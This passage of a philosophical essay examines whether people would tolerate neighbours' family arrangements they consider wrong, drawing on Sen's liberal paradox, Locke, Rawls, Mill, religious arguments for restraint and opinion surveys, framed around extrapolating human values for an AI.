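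Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, uses Gibbard's example about marriage to show that tradable rights also reward lying. Edwin's first choice is for both him and Angelina to stay single. His second is to marry her, and he would hate to see her marry the judge. Angelina's first choice is to marry Edwin, her second is to stay single, and her last is to marry the judge. If both are honest, Edwin stays single.

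Suppose Angelina instead lies and says she would rather marry the judge than stay single. If Edwin insists on staying single, she can use her own right to marry the judge, which he would hate. Under Gibbard's rule, he waives his right to stay single and marries Angelina, as she wanted all along. If the judge left town, Edwin would stay single, even though nobody was going to marry the judge. Edwin could also lie in return. Karni concludes that whether the result is just depends on what we think of choices based on threats, counter-threats and cheating.

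Salles instead proposed weaker rights, under which a person's preference only prevents society from ranking the pair the other way round. Society may still call it a tie. One rule that respects these rights ranks one option above another only when everyone agrees, and otherwise declares a tie. It produces no cycles, but the two households agree only that ET beats TE. The rule would therefore accept TT, ET or EE and exclude only TE, the outcome in which each household lives as it wishes. Salles and Zhang add that the impossibility returns if "at least as good as" has to be transitive, meaning that if a is at least as good as b and b at least as good as c, then a must be at least as good as c.

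### Choosing not to press a preference

Sen preferred to limit the Pareto principle. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, explain that his solution depends on a liberal individual, who asks society to count her preferences only when they are compatible with what others want within their own protected spheres.

Suppose the egalitarian is liberal in this sense. She still thinks ET is better than TE, but she does not want society to count that preference, because the traditionalist wants to live by headship in his own home. Without her preference, there is no unanimous preference for the Pareto principle to apply to, so the cycle breaks and society can choose TE. Only one of the two neighbours needs to be liberal in this way.

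Sen's conditional Pareto principle takes account of such commitments. Chang questions whether it differs much from the ordinary Pareto principle, because if the egalitarian refuses to swap, then all things considered she does not prefer the swap, and nobody has overridden a unanimous preference. Sen had already resisted this inference, arguing that someone who refuses the swap might still be happier with it. He defined utility by happiness or well-being rather than by what people choose. The two disagree about what counts as a preference, but both can accept mutual permission when someone refuses the swap on principle.

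This solution fits toleration because the egalitarian keeps her objection but has a stronger reason not to act on it. It also resembles Yudkowsky's view that a person's volition should include only the desires she would want it to include. But it works only if someone in each conflict is already willing to hold back. The Southern Baptist delegates who think lawmakers have a duty to uphold moral truth would presumably want their preferences about other people's marriages to count.

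People must also agree on what belongs to someone's protected sphere. Gotoh and colleagues treat the colour of a person's shirt as uncontroversially private, but say that people's choices interact in marriage, since a woman cannot marry a man who remains single. How a couple divide authority at home seems closer to the shirt, but it seems less private once neighbours worry about what the daughters are learning. Gotoh and colleagues quote the economist M. J. Farrell, who expected the line between private and social choices to remain "a major political issue".

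Gotoh and colleagues propose letting people rank rules as well as results, so that each option is an outcome together with the procedure that produced it. The egalitarian could say she would like every household on the street to share the work, but would rather see headship next door than have the law impose equality. They identify conditions under which a society could use such rankings to assign basic personal rights consistently. The proposal is close to second-order agreement, because people can disagree about the best outcome while preferring the same procedure.

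### Leaving some preferences out of the count

Another solution is to ignore meddlesome preferences whether or not the people who hold them agree. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. In an example that Chang quotes, a white applicant's preference for a law school that excludes black students is personal if he holds it because exclusion improves his own chances, and external if he holds it out of contempt for black people.

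Dworkin would count only personal preferences. For the two households, this sets m to zero. TE then gives each household o, while every other outcome gives at least one of them nothing. The 200 neighbours' objections to the three partners no longer count either.

Dworkin argued that counting external preferences amounts to double counting, because a person's prospects would then depend on how much others liked or respected his way of life, as well as on what they wanted for themselves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving these preferences out might be undercounting, since it ignores something their holders care about. Chang sides with Hart. Counting a preference looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that it shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he had meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

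Dworkin also considered a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied. He argued that a theory that weighs everyone's preferences equally cannot be neutral about a preference that contradicts this equality. Chang replies that a utilitarian could try to talk the Nazi out of his view and still count his preference in the meantime, without contradicting himself. Dworkin's argument also excludes too much, because it would apply to every political theory that competes with utilitarianism, including egalitarian ones such as Rawls's.

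A narrower filter would exclude only preferences that deny people's equal worth, so it might not exclude those of people who support headship. Chang cites the legal scholar Larry Alexander, who notes that people can think it immoral for women to take on certain roles without believing that men and women differ in moral worth. Southern Baptists claim to hold this view in their article on the family. Alexander still considers these preferences intrinsically immoral, but he needs a reason to exclude them other than that they deny equal worth.

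The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our moral duties to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. This would exclude a neighbour's wish to see the three partners suffer, but not obviously a neighbour's wish to save them from sin, since he would say he was acting from goodwill.

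Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded, including altruistic ones. Chang also accepts excluding sympathies that favour some people over others, so that nepotism and tribalism don't influence public policy. Excluding these preferences is a drastic step for families, because much of what people want from family law is the ability to look after particular people. A grandmother who wants more help for her own grandchildren, for example, has an external preference.

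Chang does count moral beliefs when they shape what people want for themselves. He would give full weight to the headship couple's religious wish to live by headship, but none to their wish that others do the same. But he openly derives this rule from liberal principles of equal concern and of letting people decide what they value, so he gives people who believe the law should uphold moral truth no independent reason to accept it.

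The exclusion therefore assumes a good deal of liberalism. If the builders of an AI imposed the exclusion before extrapolating anyone's values, a permissive rule would follow almost automatically, and the headship couple could fairly say that the builders had chosen the rule. Sen's version is less open to this complaint because it lets each person decide whether to press their own preferences.

### Which meddlesome preferences would survive

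Extrapolation might remove some of these preferences without any such rule. Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, which their behaviour shows, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. LessWrong lists his theory among the closest academic precursors of extrapolated volition. But Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences in a separate step rather than relying on better information and reasoning to remove them.

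In *On The Convergence of Human Ethics At Reflective Equilibrium*, the blogger Ozy Brennan asks a similar question, whether people in reflective equilibrium would agree, and reaches no firm conclusion. Brennan uses the term for the moral beliefs you would hold if you had all the relevant information, thought calmly for as long as you needed and made your beliefs consistent. Brennan also imagines that people in this state have perfect empathy.

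Preferences that rest on factual errors seem the least likely to survive extrapolation. But values can affect which facts people accept. One commenter on Brennan's essay suggests that someone who wants everybody to marry and have children has a motive to doubt that sexual orientation is fixed, because marrying and having children would suit more people if orientation could change. Extrapolation could correct the belief about orientation, but the wish for more marriages and births might remain.

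The effect of reflection on hostility is harder to predict. Like the man who wanted to outlaw green shoes, someone who discovers that he mostly despises the three partners may drop his objection. Self-knowledge has less effect on someone who already knows about his hostility and accepts it. Brennan's example is Richard Hanania, an American political writer who had said openly that aesthetic preferences and "ego gratification" motivate him, including the wish to lower the status of people who represent things he dislikes. Brennan is tempted to think Hanania would change his mind on reflection, but finds it presumptuous to say so about such a self-aware person.

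Brennan also considers someone who enjoys dominating others. The usual reply is to ask what society he would choose if he didn't know what his position in it would be. But he could consistently answer that he wants to oppress others and not be oppressed himself. The argument could persuade him only if he regarded the imagined ignorance as morally relevant.

Moral and religious objections are the most likely to survive reflection, because they may not rest on a factual mistake or a motive the person disowns. A believer who has studied every fact about the three partners and feels no hatred towards them may still think God forbids their union. More reflection could change his religious views, but nobody can assume it would.

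People also interfere in others' lives with good intentions. In an experiment in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), some participants decided which smaller, earlier payments and larger, later payments others could choose from. They often removed the earlier payments, even when they could have given advice instead, and believed that this helped the people choosing. They did so even when all the payments lay in the future, so a wish to protect people from the temptation of immediate cash cannot fully explain it.

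The participants acted as if they wanted other people's choices to match their own aspirations. They did not mainly remove the options they had trouble resisting themselves. Their decisions in the laboratory also predicted their support for real paternalistic policies. Payment timing is very different from marriage, and we can't get values for o and m from the experiment. But it suggests that some meddling comes from projecting one's ideals onto other people, which a filter for malice would miss.

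### Brennan's truce and Hanania's reply

Brennan admits to having meddlesome preferences too. After learning that psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, makes people more open to new experiences, Brennan half-jokingly wanted to put it in the water supply. People who are not open to them often live good lives, and Brennan can offer no justification for wanting to change these people except disliking their incuriosity.

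Brennan therefore proposes a truce. Under it, nobody loses a job for reasons unrelated to the work, nobody drugs anyone else without consent, and everyone picks their own hair colour. People may still argue for their values and raise children in them, but they shouldn't insult or threaten those who disagree. Brennan defends the truce by claiming that o is greater than m, meaning that most people care far more about choosing their own hair colour than about choosing other people's.

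That may be true of hair, but Brennan gives no evidence for it, and marriage is a harder case. Someone who thinks that the form of the family determines whether a society survives could care a lot about what others do. Brennan also jokes that open-minded people could set the school curriculum while the others choose what the students do on Friday nights. Parents in the headship household would probably not think this trade fair.

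One objection in the essay is that the truce is cowardly and the strongest coalition should win. Brennan answers that an all-out war over values is bad for everybody except those who value war. Perhaps Brennan would also come to see incurious people as part of a valuable human diversity, and Hanania would come to see people with blue hair the same way. But Brennan notes that valuing diversity is typical of open-minded people, so this hope may rest on the assumption that everyone will end up sharing Brennan's values.

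Hanania replied in the comments that he expects few people would want blue hair or androgyny at reflective equilibrium, partly because people evolved to attract mates. He also points to a link between left-wing cultural views and unhappiness. Each side can therefore imagine that reflection would favour its own views, much as the Muslim programmers and the atheist did in Yudkowsky's story.

He also wrote that he finds polyamory "sort of disgusting" and wouldn't want it to be widespread "no matter what". But he said that Brennan had underestimated how libertarian he is, and that he is mostly happy to live and let live. If so, he would mostly leave households like the three partners' alone, despite his strong objection to them.

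But Hanania and Brennan would probably disagree about the terms. Hanania's main complaint about "wokeness" is that the government uses civil rights laws to tell private individuals and institutions what to do. Brennan wants a truce under which nobody loses a job over their private life. If an employer dismissed one of the three partners for living with the other two, Brennan would say the employer had broken the truce, while Hanania might say the government would break it by banning such dismissals.

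## Reasons each side might have to permit what it thinks wrong

Brennan and Hanania could agree to leave the three partners alone for quite different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* entry compares such an agreement to trade. If one person has apples and wants bananas, and another has bananas and wants apples, both have reason to swap even if they find each other's tastes baffling. Philosophers call this convergence, and contrast it with consensus, which counts only reasons that everyone can share. If convergence is enough, the headship couple can support a permissive rule for religious reasons that mean nothing to the sharing couple.

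But some reasons justify permitting more than others do. A reason to keep the police away from the three partners may not be a reason to register them as spouses. People would also no longer find some of these reasons convincing if they knew more and had thought for longer.

### Faith and force

The English philosopher John Locke, in *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), gave Christians three reasons why rulers should not try to save souls:

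- Rulers have no authority to do so. God never gave it to them, and people cannot hand it over, because nobody can believe on another person's orders.
- Force does not produce belief. Prison and torture can change what people do, but true religion is an inward conviction.
- Even if force could change minds, it would usually change them for the worse. Rulers disagree about religion, so most people would have to follow their prince into error, and their salvation would depend on where they were born.

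Locke's case for toleration applies even when people know which religion is true. He imagines two rival churches in Constantinople, each convinced that it is the orthodox one. Even if everyone could see which was correct, he says, that church would have no right to destroy the other, because a true religion cannot save people who do not believe in it. So if the headship couple became certain of their faith after long reflection, they would still have this reason not to force it on anyone.

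Jonas Proast, a contemporary critic of Locke, replied that force can work indirectly. A post on Oxford University Press's blog explains that penalties for missing church could get people to attend and hear the official teaching, which some would come to believe. Locke answered that this would not produce sincere belief. Jeremy Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, finds Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing". However, *Locke and the politics and theology of toleration* warns against treating supporting claims, such as the ineffectiveness of persecution, as the centre of Locke's theory. Proast's reply does not affect Locke's point that rulers have no authority over souls.

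The three households need more than freedom of belief, because a state can stop three adults from living together whatever they believe. Ferg and Hall (2022), in *Orthodoxy, Orthopraxy, and Locke's Arguments for Toleration*, raise the same problem for religion. They argue that most non-Christian religions emphasize correct practice more than correct belief, and a state can in principle compel practice. They think Locke's other arguments still apply, because rulers may interfere with practice only for the public good, and a wider power would give them an excuse for conquest and greed.

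Locke comes close to defending the households. He says nobody is angry with a neighbour for a mistake in managing his estate or "in marrying his daughter". (He assumes that fathers arrange marriages.) He adds that rulers leave greed and idleness unpunished, though everyone calls them sins, because these sins do not violate other people's rights. But he says a sect may not practise "promiscuous uncleanness", which he puts alongside sacrificing infants, because neither is lawful in ordinary life. That reasoning does not help the three partners if the law already forbids their household.

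His example of baptism is more useful to them. A ruler may order parents to wash their infants if washing prevents disease, but may not order them to baptize their infants to purify their souls. Likewise, a state could not ban the three partners' household to save them from sin, but it could consider a ban to protect children. The headship couple could accept this limit and still support a ban if they thought the evidence about children justified it.

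### Catholic and Muslim arguments for restraint

The Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965), the Catholic Church's declaration on religious freedom, also combines certainty with restraint. The council professes that Catholicism is the one true religion and that everyone has a duty to seek the truth and live by it. But it holds that people can fulfil this duty properly only if nobody coerces them. It bases the right to religious freedom on human nature and dignity, so even people who neglect the search for truth keep that right. The council also recalls the parable in which weeds and wheat grow together until the harvest at the end of the world. Becoming more certain of Catholicism would therefore not weaken a Catholic's reasons for restraint.

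The declaration gives families the right to live their "own domestic religious life" under the guidance of parents. Parents may choose their children's religious education, and the state must not burden them unfairly for their choice of school. These protections suit the headship couple well.

It promises the three partners much less, especially if their household has nothing to do with religion. The council lets governments restrict freedom when public order requires it, and public order includes guarding public morality. A Catholic legislator could argue that their household offends public morality, but he would also have to show that restricting it was necessary. The council also allows a state to give one religion special recognition as long as it protects everyone else's freedom. By analogy, a state could recognise only one kind of marriage and leave other households alone.

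The legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im makes an Islamic argument that extends more easily to family life. In a 2012 text on the Brookings website, he writes that state enforcement of Sharia is "neither desirable nor possible". He holds that Muslims should follow God's will from conviction and choice, and The Immanent Frame's *Islam and authority* compares this reasoning with Locke's. Sharia covers marriage as well as worship, so on this view a wife who obeys her husband only because a court orders her to has not fulfilled a religious duty.

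Most Muslims would agree that people must accept Islam freely, but many would say that a state may sometimes enforce its rules on those who have. An-Na'im also separates Islam from the state but not from politics, so Muslims could still campaign for a marriage law that reflected their values, within constitutional and human rights safeguards.

These religious arguments mostly support "no punishment". They give a believer no reason to call the three partners married or to subsidise them.

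### Why sincere people disagree

The burdens of judgement are Rawls's explanation of why sincere and competent people reach different moral conclusions. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he lists six:

1. The evidence is complex and conflicting.
2. People who agree about what is relevant may still weigh it differently.
3. Moral concepts are vague, and hard cases require judgement.
4. People's experience of life affects how they assess evidence and values.
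5. There are often different kinds of moral considerations on both sides of a question.
6. No society has room for every value, so people must choose between them.

All six apply to families. The sharing couple and the headship couple may both care about fairness and loyalty, for example, but weigh them differently because they grew up in very different homes. Rawls asks each couple to see that the other could reject their view without being stupid or wicked, and that it would therefore be unreasonable to impose that view on the other couple by law. He doesn't ask either couple to doubt their own view.

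The signatories of the Danvers Statement go part of the way towards accepting this reason when they acknowledge that genuine evangelicals disagree with them. Someone who thinks that God has made his will plain, and that people miss it only through pride, would reject it. Rawls counts accepting the burdens of judgement as part of being a reasonable citizen, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, risks excluding too many people from the public whose agreement matters.

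The burdens of judgment may also apply to the question of what to permit. Critics ask why reasonable people should disagree about the good life but agree about justice, when the same difficulties affect both. The Southern Baptist delegates could say that their view of what law is for is as reasonable as Rawls's.

Public reason liberals, who work in Rawls's tradition, often start with a presumption in favour of liberty and then require that everyone subject to a coercive law have sufficient reason to endorse it. The three partners have no sufficient reason to endorse a ban on their own household, so this test supports "no punishment".

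Legal recognition is harder, because philosophers disagree about whether non-coercive laws must also pass the test. Colin Bird thinks laws that affect citizens' status must pass it even when they force nobody to do anything. The three partners could then say they have no reason to endorse a law that reserves marriage for couples, and the headship couple could say the same about a law that extends it to three people. Gerald Gaus's answer to this kind of deadlock is that people may object to every rule on offer and still prefer several of them to having no rule. The headship couple might accept a civil contract for the three partners on this basis.

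### Reciprocity and the veil of ignorance

Some people would permit their neighbours' households if their neighbours permitted theirs. HuffPost reports that after the *Obergefell* ruling on same-sex marriage, the Muslim academic Jonathan Brown argued that Muslims would respect same-sex unions if others respected sharia-based marriages. Brown still objected to same-sex unions and rejected them for Muslims. In the Al-Madina Institute's *The Shariah, Homosexuality & Safeguarding Each Other's Rights in a Pluralist Society*, he distinguishes same-sex attraction, which Muslim societies often considered natural, from particular sexual acts.

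Unlike the religious arguments, a bargain like his could support legal recognition. But it depends on what each side needs from the other, and new facts could change it, for instance if the sharing couple learned that many wives in sharia-based marriages had accepted the terms under pressure. If fear of conflict is the only reason for the bargain, it is just a modus vivendi.

Rawls's veil of ignorance is a more demanding kind of reciprocity. He asks people to choose the principles of their society without knowing their sex, wealth, religion or ideal of a good life. Someone who might turn out to be any of the three partners has a reason to want their household to be legal, and probably recognised and supported as well.

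The earlier figures show how much the veil matters. Suppose again that 40 per cent of people favour headship, 35 per cent sharing and 25 per cent the wider household. As before, o is the weight a person gives to living by their own ideal, but m is now the weight they would give to everyone else living by it too. If the law permits all three, a supporter of headship gets o + 0.4m, because 40 per cent of households follow his ideal. Behind the veil, where he could turn out to hold any of the three ideals, he can expect:

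o + (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²)m = o + 0.345m

If the law instead imposed headship on everyone, he would have a 40 per cent chance of getting o + m and otherwise get nothing, so he could expect 0.4o + 0.4m. Permission is better unless m is more than about 11 times o. When the two neighbours knew their own ideals, they both preferred permission to a swap only if o was greater than m. Rawls thought people behind the veil would guard against the worst outcome rather than calculate averages. That also favours permission, because its worst result is o + 0.25m, while the worst under imposed headship is nothing.

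The veil-of-ignorance argument works only if the veil hides people's ideals. A woman who doesn't know her sex but believes that God ordained headship could consistently choose a headship society. If the veil does hide this belief, she could ask why she should ignore what she considers the most important thing she knows when choosing the laws. The veil is a fair test only for people who already think that their religious convictions should not give them an advantage over others.

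In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, someone suggested a literal version of the veil of ignorance. An AI would simulate the society people had chosen and place them in it in random roles, for days, weeks or years at a time. Afterwards they could change their minds, and the AI would repeat the process until their preferences were stable. The person who suggested this expected men who favoured unequal roles to reconsider after living as women.

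Another participant replied that someone who really believed in unequal roles would judge their own welfare by that belief, and so would not think women were getting a bad deal. The first writer remembered growing up in a fundamentalist church where women and teenage girls hated being told to keep quiet and cover their heads. A visitor would have seen a traditional culture and missed their unhappiness. But others said they had met women who sincerely thought women should not vote.

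The simulation could correct a husband's factual mistakes about his wife's life, but the result would depend on whose values he had during it. If he kept his own memories and habits, he might hate obeying. If he also took on the outlook of a wife who believed in headship, he might be content. A critic added that people might need to live in several societies to compare them, and that giving them the reasoning skills to interpret what they saw could mean altering their minds by force. Even a perfect simulation might not change the mind of the man in Brennan's essay who enjoys dominating others, since he could hate every day as a subordinate and still want to be in charge.

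### Experiments in living and autonomy

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that society should permit "experiments of living", so that people can try different ways of life and learn from the results. The sharing couple might have seemed eccentric in 1859, and nobody could have learned how such a marriage works if the law had forbidden it. People who think there is more to learn about families can accept this reason even if they expect most of the experiments to fail.

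Mill applied his view to Mormon polygamy in Utah. He strongly disapproved of it because he thought it bound women to men who had no matching obligation to them. He still opposed suppressing it by force, provided that the women had accepted it voluntarily and dissatisfied people could leave. He also noted that nobody was asking other countries to recognise the marriages. So he supported "no punishment" without legal recognition.

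The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives a different reason in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thinks a good life in a modern society requires autonomy, which means shaping one's own life by choosing from an adequate range of options. Criminal punishment takes away much of a person's autonomy, so the state should not use it merely to stop people from living badly. But Raz values autonomy only when people use it to pursue something good. He would let the state encourage good ways of life and discourage bad ones without force, for example through taxes and subsidies. On his view, if the three partners' household were bad, the state still should not imprison them for it, but they would have no claim to public support.

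The sharing couple and the three partners could probably accept Raz's argument. The headship wife might not, if she thinks a good life means faithfully carrying out a role God gave her. She chose her marriage and may be glad of it, but she need not think her choice made it good. More reflection could strengthen this view as easily as weaken it. The fairness of an agreement based on autonomy depends partly on whether autonomy is a partisan value.

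### When better knowledge removes the reason to tolerate

People may tolerate what they think wrong because they might be mistaken, or because the evidence is too complex for them to settle the matter. Extrapolation removes these limits on their judgement, so it may also remove their reason for toleration. Nobody has tested this argument.

Suppose the sharing father thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that headship harms daughters. He estimates that a ban would do 10 units of good if headship harms them and 20 units of harm if it doesn't, because the state would have broken up decent homes. The expected good is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the expected harm is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so he tolerates headship. After extrapolation, he knows whether headship harms daughters. He then stops tolerating it either way, because he should support the ban if it does and loses this objection if it doesn't. His toleration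 would survive only if he had another reason for it, such as a belief that adults have a right to settle the terms of their own marriage.

Mill came close to acknowledging this. He wrote that different opinions and experiments of living are useful "while mankind are imperfect", and he expected people to dispute fewer doctrines as they improved. If an AI could predict how every kind of household would turn out, people would no longer need the experiments to learn from. But Mill also argued that people differ too much for any single pattern of life to suit them all. Better knowledge could strengthen that argument by showing which household suits whom.

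In discussing public justification, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that highly idealised people might share every good reason, and perhaps even their whole religious or moral outlook. They would then have nothing left to tolerate. The harder case is when they know everything relevant and still disagree.

Extrapolation would ease some of Rawls's six burdens of judgment more than others. It should largely remove the difficulty of complex evidence, and if people had grown up together, their experiences might differ less. It would not obviously make "fairness" less vague, settle how to weigh loyalty against equality, or create a society with room for every value. So it could resolve whether children with three parents do badly, but it might not resolve whether a wife's obedience is a virtue.

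Many disputes are about both evidence and values. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, a paper on how AI systems handle disagreement, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out that people may disagree partly about which facts matter. The sharing couple might judge a household by how independent the children become, and the headship couple by whether the children keep their faith. Even if a perfect study of both outcomes gave the couples the same facts, they would still reach different conclusions.

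It is uncertain whether people would tolerate the disagreements that remained. The sharing couple might respect the headship couple more once they knew that no mistake or prejudice lay behind their view. But the headship couple, who might be patient with someone who rejects God's plan through ignorance, could decide that neighbours who reject it with full knowledge have no excuse and are defying God. Locke and the Second Vatican Council give believers a reason to tolerate such neighbours anyway, because neither makes a person's freedom depend on having an excuse.

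### How far to idealise

How much toleration survives therefore depends partly on how far the procedure improves people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* entry, supporters of public reason think rules must rest on ideas that people would accept "at some level of idealization". Under full idealisation, people have perfect reasoning and complete information. Under moderate idealisation, which Gaus prefers, they have adequate information and reason fairly well, but otherwise stay close to who they are.

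Gaus and others see problems with idealising people to the point of perfect rationality, which may make no sense for creatures with limited time and memory. It may also produce conclusions that real people could not recognise as their own, and the real headship couple may have no reason to care what perfectly rational versions of themselves would say. Moderate idealisation avoids much of this and leaves most of the burdens of judgement in place, so people keep more of their reasons for toleration.

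It also keeps more of their bad values. Critics charge Gaus with allowing "rationalized evil", and their example is the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels. The philosopher Bláhová replies that Goebbels lacks capacities that Gaus requires. Other critics object to idealisation in general. Christopher Eberle thinks it reflects the biases of whoever designs it, and Nicholas Wolterstorff finds it patronising to coerce people on the basis of what an improved version of them would accept.

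Eberle's worry also applies to extrapolation. If the builders of an AI chose moderate idealisation because it preserved toleration, they would be choosing the result in advance. Yudkowsky's procedure instead extrapolates people further when their wishes fail to cohere, so it would weaken the burdens of judgement just when people disagreed most.

One reason based on human limits could still apply after full idealisation. An extrapolated headship couple would know everything, but the police and judges who enforced a ban would still make mistakes. Locke warned that a power to suppress false religion in Geneva would be used in another country to suppress the true one. The couple might therefore still want to limit what officials can do to families. This reason would be much weaker if a powerful and accurate AI enforced the ban.

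| Ground | Who can accept it | What it supports | After better information and longer reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith must be free | Believers who follow Locke or An-Na'im | Free worship; no punishment for family conduct if religious obedience must also be voluntary | Survives certainty about which religion is true |
| Human dignity | Catholics who follow the Second Vatican Council, and many others | No punishment within the limits of public morality; parents' control of religious education | Survives certainty about which religion is true |
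| Burdens of judgement | People who think their opponents sincere and competent | No punishment; perhaps legal recognition | Weakens as evidence improves, though differences over values may remain |
| Bargained reciprocity | Groups that want something from each other | Legal recognition for both sides | Lasts while each side still needs the other |
| Veil of ignorance | People willing to set aside their own ideal when choosing laws | No punishment; probably recognition and public support | Survives if they still think the veil is fair |
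| Experiments in living | People who think there is more to learn about families | No punishment | Weakens as the results become known, unless people need different households |
| Autonomy | The sharing couple and the three partners, but fewer traditionalists | No punishment; public support only for good ways of life | Survives among people who still value autonomy |

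## What surveys and citizens' assemblies show

All seven grounds in the table are reasons people could have for permitting a household they think wrong. Surveys give some evidence of how many people act on such reasons. To find toleration in Forst's sense, pollsters have to ask the same people both whether a kind of family is wrong and whether the law should allow it. They usually ask only one of these questions, or publish the answers separately.

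### Permitting what one thinks wrong

In its yearly Values and Beliefs poll, the American polling company Gallup asks both whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid and whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable or morally wrong. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026) explains that people answer the moral question regardless of what they think the law should be. Catholic World Report's *Gallup poll* (2026) reports that the latest poll surveyed 1,001 adults from 1 to 17 May, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. The results by party come from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

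| | Same-sex marriage should be legal | Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65% | 62% |
| Democrats | 87% | 81% |
| Independents | 67% | 64% |
| Republicans | 37% | 35% |

These totals imply that between 3 and 38 per cent of adults would permit the marriages without approving of the relations. The figure would be 3 per cent (65 − 62) if everyone who approved also wanted the marriages to be legal, and 38 per cent if everyone who did not approve wanted them to be legal. It is probably much nearer 3, because people who think the relations wrong are the most likely to oppose the marriages.

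Changes over time provide a little more evidence. In 2022, 71 per cent of adults gave the permissive answer to each question. In 2023 moral acceptance fell to 64 per cent while support for legal marriage stayed at 71, so at least 7 per cent of adults supported the marriages without calling the relations acceptable. That looks like toleration, but support for legal marriage has since fallen too. Among Republicans it has fallen nearly as far as moral acceptance since 2022, from 55 to 37 per cent, while moral acceptance fell from 56 to 35. If most of the Republicans who objected had found reasons for restraint that outweighed their objections, support for the law should have fallen less.

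Gallup notes that the change came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes, so some people may have followed their party on both questions. The legal question also covers only recognition, so someone who answers no may still oppose punishment.

Unmarried parents are a better case for toleration. In Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, from the same 2026 poll, 58 per cent of adults call having a baby outside marriage morally acceptable. Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues* gives 45 per cent for 2002 and 67 per cent for 2025, so acceptance has fallen sharply in a year but is still higher than in 2002. About two in five adults do not call it acceptable, yet no large political movement in the United States wants to punish unmarried parents. Many people evidently put up with something they don't approve of, though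 the poll does not show why. Some may think adults have a right to decide such things, while others may never have imagined a law against it.

The three partners would meet much more disapproval. Newswav's *America grows more socially conservative* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of adults call polygamy morally wrong. Seven per cent of Republicans, 17 per cent of Democrats and 27 per cent of independents find it acceptable. Overall acceptance rose from 7 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2025. Gallup (2020) thought the most plausible explanation for the rise up to then was that Americans were becoming more liberal on moral issues generally. Democrats' acceptance fell by 10 points between 2025 and 2026.

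Views on polygamy are an imperfect guide to views on the three partners, because the word makes many people think of one man with several wives. Some of those who call polygamy wrong may be objecting to inequality between the sexes, and might object less to three people who share authority. The question was also about morality, so it doesn't show how many of the 77 per cent would use the law against such a household.

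In India, people can respect other communities and still want to control the families formed within their own. The Pew Research Center interviewed nearly 30,000 Indian adults in 2019 and 2020 for a report on religion published in 2021. Of those interviewed, 84 per cent said respecting all religions was very important to being truly Indian. But 67 per cent of Hindus and 80 per cent of Muslims said it was very important to stop women in their own community from marrying outside it. Slightly smaller majorities said the same about men.

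These answers are consistent. A Hindu family can happily leave the Muslim family next door to its own customs and still try to stop a daughter from marrying their son. The families' respect for each other would help the couple very little. The question did not specify how such a marriage would be stopped, and many people may have had family pressure in mind rather than a law. Even so, communities could agree to leave each other alone while strong meddlesome preferences remain within each one.

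Pew's 2022 report on gender roles, which used the same interviews, also shows that people don't always combine ideals as the three households do. Among Indian adults, 87 per cent agreed that a wife must always obey her husband, but 62 per cent thought that men and women should share responsibility for looking after children, so many must hold both views. They might side with the headship couple about authority and with the sharing couple about child care.

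### Whether values are converging

The American figures on same-sex marriage suggest that people mostly permit what they approve of. If so, agreement about what to permit depends partly on whether people's first-order ideals are converging. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that moral values have moved toward liberalism over the long run. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he defines liberalism broadly as the view that people are moral equals, that individuals deserve respect for their dignity, and that gratuitous coercion and violence are wrong. Most societies in history held very different views.

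His evidence covers several centuries. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Most of the world has abolished torture, which was once a normal way to investigate witchcraft. Every country now outlaws slavery, though Aristotle approved of war to capture slaves. Democracies that once refused women the vote began to grant it around 1920.

Huemer offers this as an argument for moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths that people can know. He argues that so many societies have moved towards one coherent set of values because people are slowly discovering that liberal values are correct. He thinks this explains the trend better than the sceptics' view that our moral beliefs come only from emotions, genes and culture. If he is right, extrapolation would probably speed up the discovery. The headship couple and the sharing couple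 would then both become more reluctant to coerce anyone.

But views can also converge because people copy one another. A character in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a blog post written as a dialogue, points out that people in a dozen civilisations have adopted neckties, which doesn't prove that neckties are the objectively correct fashion. In the Overcoming Bias post *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks that rising wealth explains changes in values better than the discovery of moral truth does. He also says that opinions have changed rather than converged, and doubts that they vary less now than they did thousands of years ago.

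The article *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) accepts that values have become more liberal but explains this without appealing to moral truths. The causes it gives include socialisation, economic and technological convergence, lessons from history, and people's efforts to make their beliefs consistent. Some of these are closer to extrapolation than others. Someone who opposes slavery after noticing that it contradicts his other beliefs has done roughly what Yudkowsky's procedure would do for him, unlike someone who opposes it because his school taught him to. We can't tell from the historical record how much of the change came from each cause.

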